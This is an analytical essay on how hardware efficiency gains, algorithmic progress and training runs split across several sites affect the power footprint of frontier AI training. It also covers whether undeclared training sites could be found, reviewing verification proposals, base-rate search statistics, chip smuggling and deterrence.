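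If every part of a site full of H100s improved 207-fold, the reference run would need 1.2 megawatts instead of 255, so the limit for conventional chips is close to the lowest of the three thresholds. At 8 bits, the possible improvement is about twice as large, which would reduce the site's power to about 0.6 megawatts. This is because halving the length of the numbers only doubles the H100's speed, while it would quadruple the speed of ideal hardware.

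If the estimate's factor-of-five uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 90% chance that conventional chips could eventually bring the reference run below 10 megawatts, but only about an even chance that they could bring it below 1 megawatt.

These odds assume that memory and networks keep pace with the processor, and achieving that may be the hardest part. The model mainly covers the wires inside the arithmetic circuits. Ho and colleagues put the energy needed to read one bit from today's separate memory chips at about 5 picojoules, enough for more than 20,000 4-bit operations at the efficiency limit they calculate.

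The estimate also excludes photonic, analog in-memory and reversible hardware, and it assumes ordinary operating temperatures, so it doesn't limit how efficient new substrates could be. Nor would they need to exceed the estimate to make a site hard to find, since a 21-fold gain in efficiency would be enough to bring its power below 10 megawatts.

### Ordinary chips could cross the lower thresholds too

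Digital chips have been getting more efficient for decades, so the reference run will need less power each year even if no new substrate succeeds. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds that the efficiency of leading AI chips has doubled about every two years. Pilz and colleagues found that the efficiency of whole AI supercomputers improved by a factor of 1.34 a year. Ho and colleagues cite a slower rate for computing since 2000, with efficiency doubling every 2.7 years.

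The table shows how long each trend would take to bring the reference run below each threshold, starting from the baseline hardware.

| Yearly improvement | Years to 100 MW | Years to 10 MW | Years to 1 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.29-fold (doubling every 2.7 years) | 3 | 12 | 21 |
| 1.34-fold | 2.5 | 10 | 18 |
| 1.40-fold | 2 | 9 | 16 |

Efficiency could improve faster over the next few years. At the efficiency Epoch AI projects for Google's fifth Omaha building in July 2028, the reference run would need about 35 megawatts, an efficiency multiplier of 6.

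It is less clear whether the trend can last another ten years. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that conventional chips are approaching their limits and that further gains will require new devices and materials. In a US National Academies publication, Nvidia's Bill Dally attributes the past decade's gains in AI chips to shorter number formats, from 32 bits down to 4, rather than to smaller transistors. Developers can't keep shortening formats for long, especially in training, where most frontier runs still seem to use 8 bits. But Pilz and colleagues measured performance at 16 bits throughout, so shorter formats shouldn't account for much of the 1.34-fold yearly gain they found.

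Reaching the 10-megawatt threshold would take only about a tenth of the efficiency improvement that Ho and colleagues consider possible, so it seems ordinary chips could get there sometime in the 2030s. Reaching one megawatt would take nearly all of that improvement, and progress would probably slow well before then.

All of these periods, however, apply to a run that stays at 10^27 operations, while frontier runs have grown about fivefold a year.

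## How larger runs, better algorithms and multiple sites change the answer

Growth in frontier runs and gains in hardware efficiency push power in opposite directions. If the computing capacity behind the largest runs grows g-fold a year and hardware efficiency grows e-fold, then

yearly growth in power = g / e

### How fast frontier power is growing

Pilz and colleagues found that g was 2.5 and e was 1.34 for leading AI supercomputers between 2019 and 2025. The formula gives a 1.9-fold yearly rise in power, close to the 2.0-fold rise they measured separately. The number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, contributing equally to g. If these trends continued, the leading machine of June 2030 would have two million chips and need 9 gigawatts.

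Epoch AI's figures from 2026 show similar or slightly faster growth in power. The efficiency values in the last two rows follow from the other two columns.

| What is growing | Computing, per year | Efficiency, per year | Power, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 2.5-fold | 1.34-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Largest single site, since mid-2024 | 3.3-fold | 1.4-fold | 2.3-fold |
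| Largest training runs | 5-fold | 2.3-fold | 2.2-fold |

The single-site power trend comes from only six records, and in two of them Amazon's New Carlisle site broke its own record. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 1.9-fold to 2.7-fold for yearly growth. It also expects three sites to set new records in 2028 with only about half the power that the trend predicts. A separate fit to the projected sites gives growth of 1.5-fold a year, which Epoch AI treats as weak evidence of a slowdown. Growth averaged about twofold a year from the first record, at 237 megawatts, to Colossus 2's 1,246 megawatts in November 2026, so yearly doubling is a reasonable round figure.

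Epoch AI estimates that the power drawn by training runs has grown 2.2-fold a year, much more slowly than the number of operations they perform. More efficient hardware explains a factor of about 1.4 a year of the difference. The remaining factor of 1.6 has to come from longer runs, shorter number formats and better utilization, none of which can improve for long. If runs reached their nine-month limit and their operations still grew fivefold a year, with only hardware efficiency improving, their power would grow 3.6-fold a year. That is faster than developers have been enlarging single sites, so runs would have to grow more slowly, use more of each site or spread over several sites. Epoch AI expects the largest run of 2030 to draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts.

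### How long a one-time gain lasts

Suppose a new substrate cuts the energy per operation once, and then improves at the same yearly rate as digital chips. Growth in power eventually cancels the saving:

years of growth offset = log(one-time gain) / log(yearly growth in power)

With yearly doubling, a 10-fold gain offsets 3.3 years of growth and a 100-fold gain offsets 6.6 years. The table also covers other growth rates and a 2.35-fold gain, the most that replacing only the processors could achieve.

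| Yearly growth in power | 2.35-fold gain (years) | 10-fold gain (years) | 100-fold gain (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2.1 | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| 2-fold | 1.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 2.3-fold | 1.0 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 3.6-fold | 0.7 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

A 100-fold gain would bring a run of today's largest size down to about 2 megawatts. With yearly doubling, the largest run of the day would pass 10 megawatts again after a little over two years, and 100 megawatts after about five and a half. Cheaper computing may also lead developers to run larger jobs, which would shorten these periods.

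A new kind of hardware could keep the power used for frontier training low permanently only if its efficiency also improved faster than that of digital chips. Computing capacity is growing 2.5-fold a year, so the hardware's efficiency would have to grow at the same rate to hold power steady.

### The power needed for a fixed capability

A regulator may care less about the largest run of the year than about any run that produces a model with a particular dangerous ability. The power needed for such a run falls over time, because developers find ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. If the number of operations needed falls a-fold a year, then after n years

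power for the same capability = power today / (a × e)^n

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the computing needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. That makes *a* about 2.7. The next table starts from the reference run and combines this rate with Pilz and colleagues' 1.34-fold yearly gain in hardware efficiency. Its second column shows the largest run at the time, with power doubling every year.

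| Years from now | Largest run (MW) | Operations for today's capability | Power for today's capability (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 210 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 210 |
| 1 | 420 | 3.7 × 10^26 | 58 |
| 2 | 840 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 16 |
| 3 | 1,700 | 5.1 × 10^25 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 3,400 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6,700 | 7.0 × 10^24 | 0.34 |

After five years, the largest training run would need several gigawatts. A run that matched today's best model would need about 1/20,000 as much power, or about as much as two GB200 racks.

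With algorithmic progress included, a run of equal capability falls below 10 megawatts in about 2.4 years on ordinary digital chips, instead of about ten years. On a substrate with a tenfold advantage, it would take about seven months. New hardware would therefore matter here too, but a tenfold gain would bring that date forward by only 1.8 years at the combined rate of progress the table assumes.

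The first developer to reach a new capability still has to do the large run. The table applies to later developers and assumes they know the better methods. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that regulators would have to lower a limit on training operations as methods improve. It adds that monitoring computing hardware would probably stop working altogether if a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

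### How certain the rate of algorithmic progress is

The 231-model estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the halving time of 4.5 to 14.3 months, or between 6.3-fold and 1.8-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports two other measurements close to the central value. The computing needed for image classification halved every nine months. Adjusted for cheaper hardware, the price of running openly available language models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell about 3.2-fold a year, although this measures the cost of using models, not training them.

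*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), using a different method, gets a higher central estimate of sixfold a year. It combines many benchmarks into one capability score and uses families of models with the same training recipe to estimate how much extra computing raises that score. It counts any improvement beyond that as algorithmic progress. Estimates from the three families it used ranged from no progress to 50-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year.

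Researchers also dispute whether a single yearly rate makes sense. A rate of 2.7-fold a year comes to about 22,000-fold over a decade. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested the main innovations in small training runs and found a combined gain of only 7.9-fold. Most of the difference comes from the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text word by word, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The advantage of that move grows with the size of the run. At the scale of 2023's models, the paper estimates a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.3-fold a year, with 72% of it (on a logarithmic scale) from the Transformer. A better balance between model size and training data accounts for most of the rest.

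This is a problem for the later rows of the table. The run needed for a fixed capability gets smaller each year, so if the best new methods mainly help large runs, the power it needs will fall more slowly than the formula predicts. Progress that depends on a few big changes is also hard to extrapolate. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that algorithmic research is mostly intellectual work, which AI could automate relatively early and so speed up.

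Over five years, the result depends heavily on the rate. At twofold a year, matching today's capability would take 1.5 megawatts, about as much as a medium-sized data center. At sixfold, it would take 6 kilowatts, less than a single server with eight H100s. The lower figure is hard to believe and mostly shows how quickly uncertainty in the rate compounds. Even at the slower rate, the run would fall below 10 megawatts in a little over three years.

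### What several sites have to exchange

A developer can also lower the power each site draws by dividing one run among several sites. Developers already split runs among neighbouring buildings, and *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes this as inevitable for a cluster of that size. Splitting a run over longer distances is harder because of the data the sites have to exchange.

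The simplest method is data parallelism. Every site holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the training data. What the sites pool at each step is a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives the direction and size of the correction. Every copy then gets the same update, as *Agora* (2026) explains, so that the copies don't drift apart. If the sites form a ring, the exchange takes roughly

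time per exchange = fibre length × 5 microseconds per km + size of gradient / bandwidth

The 5 microseconds is how long light takes to travel a kilometre in optical fibre.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* uses this approach to design a 10-gigawatt run, 50 times the size of the reference run. It divides the run among 23 sites in the eastern United States, each beside a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and joins them with 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The model has 72 trillion weights, and each step lasts about five seconds. Each gradient exchange takes 220 milliseconds, most of it spent sending the data, since light covers the whole network in only 24 milliseconds. The exchange requires 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of a modern transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about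 $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, and would delay a 100-day run by at most five days.

The reference run would need far less. With the example model of 2 trillion weights and a million training steps, each step would take 8.6 seconds. At 16 bits per weight, the gradient is 32 trillion bits. To send it in 5% of a step, neighbouring sites would need a link of about 75 terabits per second, which two pairs of fibres could carry at the speeds Epoch AI assumes.

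Distance can slow training more if the exchange of data between sites is less well organised. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) simulated data centers tens to hundreds of kilometres apart and found that the delay can significantly lower the GPUs' utilization. The loss depends largely on how many messages have to wait for earlier ones. A hundred successive round trips between sites 500 kilometres apart would add half a second to every step. If utilization fell from 40% to 36%, the reference run's total power would rise from 210 to about 233 megawatts.

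### Exchanging less often

With DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps between exchanges, then sends only the overall change in its weights. A newer version sends the model in small pieces in the background so that the chips can keep working. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that lets each group of chips continue even when another group is slow or has failed. With eight groups, this version needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, the eight groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training.

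The models were about as good as conventionally trained ones at up to 9 billion weights. But the real experiments used on the order of a thousand chips. The one with the most operations trained a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens. That took about 3 × 10^22 operations, one thirty-thousandth as many as the reference run.

Other tests covered real distances. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights between two data centers 1,000 kilometres apart in May 2025. Google DeepMind (2026) trained one with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. At 16 bits per weight, sending the whole model once would take between 38 and 96 seconds, so exchanging it at every step would have been impractical. In June 2026, Epoch AI noted that developers still rarely joined several campuses into one training cluster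 and had demonstrated it only below frontier scale.

Reinforcement learning is easier to divide between sites, because the chips that generate attempts need little from the others except up-to-date weights. *TensorHub* (2026) trained a model on 16 GPUs in one data center and generated attempts on 8 GPUs in another. Each step took 60 seconds, and only two of the generating GPUs had to wait 2.5 seconds for the transfer between the data centers.

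None of these methods depends on GPUs. *GeoPipe* (2025) trained across three data centers with 64 of Huawei's Ascend processors. Douillard and colleagues combined two kinds of TPU in one run without losing quality, although one kind was 18% slower. A run could probably combine sites with different kinds of hardware, provided each site could send its weight changes as ordinary digital numbers. An analyst who identified the chips at one site could not assume that the other sites were equally efficient.

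### Less power per site, the same total

If N equal sites share a run without any loss, each needs 1/N of the power:

power per site = total power / N

For any single site, this has the same effect as hardware that is N times as efficient, but the run's total power, energy, heat and number of chips stay the same. The last column applies the same division to the largest run after five years of yearly doubling.

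| Number of sites | Reference run, per site (MW) | Largest run in five years, per site (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 | 6,700 |
| 2 | 105 | 3,400 |
| 10 | 21 | 670 |
| 23 | 9 | 290 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 67 |

Dividing the run among sites can even raise the total power it needs. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that going from one group to eight with DiLoCo reduces performance as much as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5. If the same trend holds, ten sites would need about 330 megawatts in total, or 33 each. Douillard and colleagues' later results suggest a smaller loss, at least for small models.

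Developers consider using several sites mainly because gigawatts of power are hard to get in one place. Epoch AI expects them to prefer single large campuses for as long as they can, since a divided run is harder to manage and needs permits in several regions. The 23 sites it describes would average more than 400 megawatts, so each would still be a very large electrical load. The 4,800 kilometres of new fibre would also require permits and construction work.

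The extreme case is training over the ordinary internet, on computers that many different people own. As of December 2025, the largest such runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's total or less. They had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, but Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up with the frontier this decade. Reaching a fixed capability would be much easier, because better algorithms reduce the operations needed. At 2.7-fold algorithmic progress a year, matching the reference run in five years would take 7 × 10^24 operations, only about 12 times the largest internet run so far. Epoch AI thinks these runs could grow 50-fold to 5,000-fold. Spreading the work over 10,000 computers might require six times as many operations, but the growth needed would still be within that range.

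## Finding undeclared sites among ordinary industry

Most of the methods described so far measure a site whose location is already known. To find an undeclared site, analysts have to search a whole country and check thousands of places that mostly have nothing to do with AI.

An error rate that hardly matters when checking a known site can make a search across many sites impractical. If thermal images wrongly suggest a computing load at one ordinary site in a hundred, they are a good test for a single suspicious building, but a search of 10,000 factories, mines and warehouses would produce about 100 false leads. The thermal image of the Rockdale bitcoin mine was informative because the site was already known to be a mine, and the only question was which parts were running.

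An analyst also learns less from a negative result when searching a whole province than when checking a known building for outdoor cooling equipment. The search may find nothing because there are no sites or because it missed them, and the analyst can't tell which without knowing what share of sites such a search usually finds.

### How much of the world's AI computing outsiders have found

The best available estimate, from Epoch AI, is that its database covered 46% of deployed AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The listed sites have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. If they average roughly 1,000 H100e per megawatt, the database is missing about 18 million H100e, enough for more than 100 reference runs at once. At 79% coverage, it would still be missing about 4 million.

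Part of this gap is deliberate. Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and has concentrated on the United States, so the 46% doesn't measure how much an all-out search would find. But almost none of these operators were hiding, and Epoch AI found many of their sites through company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. A search for undeclared sites would have fewer such leads and probably find a smaller share.

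While searching images of an Ohio business park for one of the sites of Meta's Prometheus, Epoch AI came across data centers belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. This is encouraging, though the researchers already expected to find a data center in that area.

Sites below 100 megawatts are the acknowledged weak spot, because they attract less attention and could add up to a lot of computing. Hardware 2.1 times as efficient as the baseline would be enough to bring the reference run into this range.

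Epoch AI can estimate how much its database is missing only because it has a separate estimate of how many AI chips companies have sold. A machine built from unfamiliar hardware would be missing from both the database and the sales estimate, so calculated coverage could be 46%, or even 100%, while the machine remained unknown.

### What one warning sign is worth

In a hypothetical country with 10,000 industrial loads, one is a hidden training site. A test has a 90% chance of flagging the hidden site and a 1% chance of flagging each ordinary site. On average it flags 0.9 hidden sites and about 100 ordinary ones, so any one flagged site has about a 0.9% chance (0.9/100.9) of being the hidden one.

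A second test of the same quality improves this greatly if its errors are independent of the first's. On average, 0.81 hidden sites and one ordinary site would set off both, so a site that did so would have a 45% chance of being the hidden one. In general,

odds = (1 / number of ordinary sites) × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)^n

where n is the number of independent tests. Here each test multiplies the odds by 90. The table converts the odds to probabilities for searches of different sizes.

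| Sites to search | Flagged by one test | Flagged by two | Flagged by three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 45% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 0.09% | 7% | 88% |
| Chance that the hidden site is flagged | 90% | 81% | 73% |

More efficient hardware needs less power for the same training, so searchers have to look further down the table, among smaller loads, which are much more common than large ones. They need about one more independent test for every hundredfold increase in the number of comparable sites.

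As the last row shows, requiring three alarms makes a false accusation unlikely but misses the hidden site more than a quarter of the time.

How strict the screening should be depends on how many sites inspectors can visit. New START, the expired nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. At that rate, visiting the 101 sites flagged by one test would take more than five years, while visiting the one or two flagged by both tests would take a few weeks. If a country allowed hundreds of short visits, that one test could be enough.

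Dividing a run among several sites makes each one smaller and harder to detect, but it also gives the search more sites to find. If a run used ten sites and each had a 20% chance of being flagged, the search would have an 89% chance of flagging at least one, provided the chances were independent. (If all ten had the same design, a test that missed one might well miss them all.) Any given flagged site would still have only about a 2% chance of being part of the run.

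### Which signs are really independent

A second sign helps only if it rules out most of the ordinary sites that the first one flagged. The next table keeps the 10,000 loads and the 90% detection rate but varies how often the second sign also flags those ordinary sites.

| Share of false alarms that the second test repeats | Chance that a site flagged by both is the hidden one |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 45% |
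| 10% | 7% |
| 50% | 1.6% |

Many of the signs described in earlier sections would wrongly flag the same sites. A bitcoin mine with a large substation also has large transformers, a lot of cooling and warm surfaces, because it uses a lot of power. These three additional signs can make an estimate of its power use more accurate, but they add little evidence that it trains AI.

| Sign | What it mainly follows | Same run on hardware ten times as efficient |
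|---|---|---|
| Grid connection, substation, cooling, heat | Megawatts | A tenth as large |
| Rhythm in the power draw | Megawatts and synchronized work | A tenth as large, or less |
| Floor area | Number and size of racks | Could stay the same |
| Chip purchases | Number of known AI chips | Could disappear |
| Spending | Price of hardware and buildings | Unknown |
| Special supplies, such as helium | Type of hardware | Could appear for the first time |
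| Reports from insiders | Number of people who know | Depends on who builds it |

Uranium enrichment lost a similar power signature when centrifuges replaced gaseous diffusion.

Spending is a fairly independent sign, because banks and suppliers keep records of payments regardless of how much heat a site gives off. Epoch AI uses a standard cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utility works. At those prices, the reference run's site would cost about $6.6 billion. A site that needed a tenth of the power would cost $660 million by the same method, but this assumes that all hardware costs the same per watt. If the non-GPU hardware cost as much per operation as GPUs, the hardware alone would still cost about $4.5 billion.

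Reports from insiders are the sign that depends least on the type of hardware. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year and decides independently. The chance of at least one report that year is 92% if 500 people know, but 22% if 50 do. More efficient hardware might need fewer builders and electricians, but a new substrate would need people to invent, manufacture and program it, and some of them would have worked on it for years before the site existed.

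### What the verification proposals rely on

Few serious proposals depend on images or power data alone. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, makes the modest claim that physical computing resources are easier to monitor than data and algorithms. That could remain true of a photonic or superconducting machine even if it were much harder to find than a GPU cluster.

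In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil and colleagues describe ten methods. Governments can use five of them without the suspected country's consent: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial records and whistleblowers. Three more are inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers. The last two would build location tracking or automatic reporting into the chips. The methods are meant to cover one another's weaknesses.

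Some of these methods depend more than others on the hardware being today's chips. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centers, and it requires only that the hardware give off enough heat. They also suggest using a site's electricity use to estimate how many operations it performs and whether it exceeds a permitted size, but this requires knowing the hardware's efficiency. Customs data works only if officials recognise the components. Inspections depend least on the hardware, since an inspector can test an unfamiliar machine, but somebody has to choose the site first.

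The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a model for that step, because it lets members request a short-notice inspection when they suspect a violation. Under a similar rule, members of an agreement could request inspections based on fairly weak evidence from images or power records. Wasil and colleagues also point out that nuclear inspectors use satellite images to check countries' declarations and plan visits. There, the images are most useful for deciding where to look next.

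*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, treats the search for hidden sites as a separate goal from checking what known data centers do. It proposes six "largely independent" layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure the chips' power draw and similar quantities
- whistleblower programmes
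- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources only as supplements, which they consider less robust. That ranking seems right for a search. The layers are also more independent of one another than a count of chillers and a substation's capacity, because an employee's report and a network device can fail for quite different reasons.

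The three technical layers are of limited use against a site nobody has found. Inspectors can't attach a sensor to a chip before they locate it, and security features work only in chips that have them. The three layers that involve people apply to every part of the task, including hidden sites, and could start soonest, but it is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

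Baker and colleagues consider only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. Counting chips is reasonable for GPUs but would not work for every type of hardware. About 15 shoebox-sized units of imec's superconducting design would be enough for the reference run, so a rule would have to be based on the number of operations instead.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the most sceptical of the three about finding buildings. MIRI wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards and not relying on finding secret data centers. They think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others and may not reliably distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings.

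Epoch AI is more confident about the second point, since it identifies modern AI data centers by their combination of cooling equipment, generators and substation. Its evidence mostly concerns very large sites. There is less disagreement on the first point than it might seem, because Epoch AI usually knows who owns a site before it concludes that the chips inside are for AI, and it would not have that information for an undeclared site.

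Narrowing a search to data centers would still help a lot. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity. If the hidden site were one of 500 data centers instead of one of 10,000 industrial loads, a positive result on a single test of the quality assumed above would raise a site's chance of being the hidden one from 0.2% to 15%. Positive results on two independent tests would raise it to 94%.

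Scher and Thiergart's main argument for tracking chips is that a large run could be split among small sites. A run on 100,000 H100s could use 20 sites with 5,000 each, and each site would need about 6 megawatts, as much as some 5,500 American homes. They think a state that had the chips could hide clusters of that size and could easily afford an extra cost of, say, 30% for dividing the run. They are more hopeful about finding sites with more than 50,000 chips. A site with 50,000 H100s would need about 65 megawatts, but if the chips were ten times as efficient, a site with the same computing capacity would need about 6.5 megawatts.

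Better hardware therefore strengthens Scher and Thiergart's case against relying on power, but it could also weaken their alternative, which is to track chips. Inspectors could plausibly follow each chip from production to data center because fewer than 20 factories make the leading AI chips. But Hermes, IBM's analog chip, uses an older manufacturing process, and a new substrate might not need those factories at all. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that tracking depends on whether other ways of making chips become viable, and that the kinds of hardware used for AI could change.

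They use the definition of an AI chip in US export controls, which depends on a chip's total performance, its performance for its size, and whether the maker markets it for data centers. A definition based on performance could include a photonic processor, provided regulators had a fair way to measure its speed.

They also suggest comparing a declared site's actual power draw with what its declared chips should use. This is already difficult where old and new chips, or AI and other computers, share a building, and more efficient hardware would require much greater accuracy. At a 210-megawatt site, a 10% error is 21 megawatts, enough for the whole reference run on hardware ten times as efficient as the baseline.

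*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* devotes an appendix to ways of locating existing chips, so it likewise does not rely on heat and power lines alone.

### How much computing a covert project might get

*AI 2040*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a "Plan A" in which the United States and China take joint control of the supply of AI chips, locate the existing ones and move them to data centers that both can inspect. Its supplement on covert projects estimates that a Chinese effort to divert chips, started a year before the deal, could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

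*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, rounds this to 1.5% hidden and 98.5% found. It also restates the result as finding at least 98.5% of China's own chips, a much stronger claim. If China had a tenth of the world's computing, a hidden 1.4% of the world total would be 14% of China's.

These small percentages still amount to a lot of computing. The supplement's median estimate of what such a project could divert, before anyone tried to find it, was about 1.5 million H100e, slightly more than Colossus 2 has today. That much computing would need about 2.2 gigawatts on the baseline hardware, or roughly 800 megawatts after three years of 1.4-fold yearly improvement in energy efficiency. Plan A estimates that the project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, because the legal projects would have far more computing.

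The record of smuggling is the best reason to doubt the estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the computing in the country. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, so more than half of the median estimate is not tied to any specific case. Customer records did not prevent this smuggling, and Plan A relies on them for chips outside the giant data centers.

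The smuggling figures suggest that the upper part of the supplement's range deserves more weight than the lower part, but they do not show that the whole range is too low. The smugglers were evading American export controls that China's government had not agreed to, while Plan A has inspectors from both sides and checks at the factories. China could still cheat under such a deal, but under far closer inspection.

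Both the estimate and this criticism assume known chips. The supplement's percentages are shares of existing AI computing, most of which is in enormous data centers or appears in the accounts of a few companies. If a country developed its own efficient hardware in secret, no foreign customer record would include it, and a machine with 1.5 million H100e might need 220 megawatts instead of 2,200. *Introducing Plan A* does include a related prediction, that such deals will become impossible once people can train a dangerous model on the kind of hardware a university owns, and gives this as a reason to finish the plan within a few decades.

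### Can states deter what they can't observe?

Some strategists would rely on threats instead of an agreement. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too close. The essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* replies that deterrence works only if states can observe one another's progress, and that this is harder than the proposal assumes.

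In the base-rate example, a state that attacked a site based on one test would hit an ordinary one more than 99 times out of 100. With two independent tests, it would still be wrong more often than right. Even a correctly identified data center might be used to answer users' questions rather than to train models, and no one could tell from its size how capable its models were.

A threat can deter without perfect detection. A government that expects a 50% chance of discovery and a severe response may decide not to start. After a warning sign, its rivals can demand an inspection, question defectors or collect better intelligence before resorting to sabotage. This argument is more convincing for a project that needs years of work by many people than for one that could succeed within weeks of the first warning.

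The essay's objection does not depend on GPUs, and more efficient hardware strengthens it because a rival could make more progress for each megawatt that others can see. Supporters of deterrence can reply that the most advanced projects will remain enormous. That holds if the largest runs keep growing faster than hardware improves, as they have so far. However, a state with a large enough lead in efficiency could match the frontier from a site of ordinary size.
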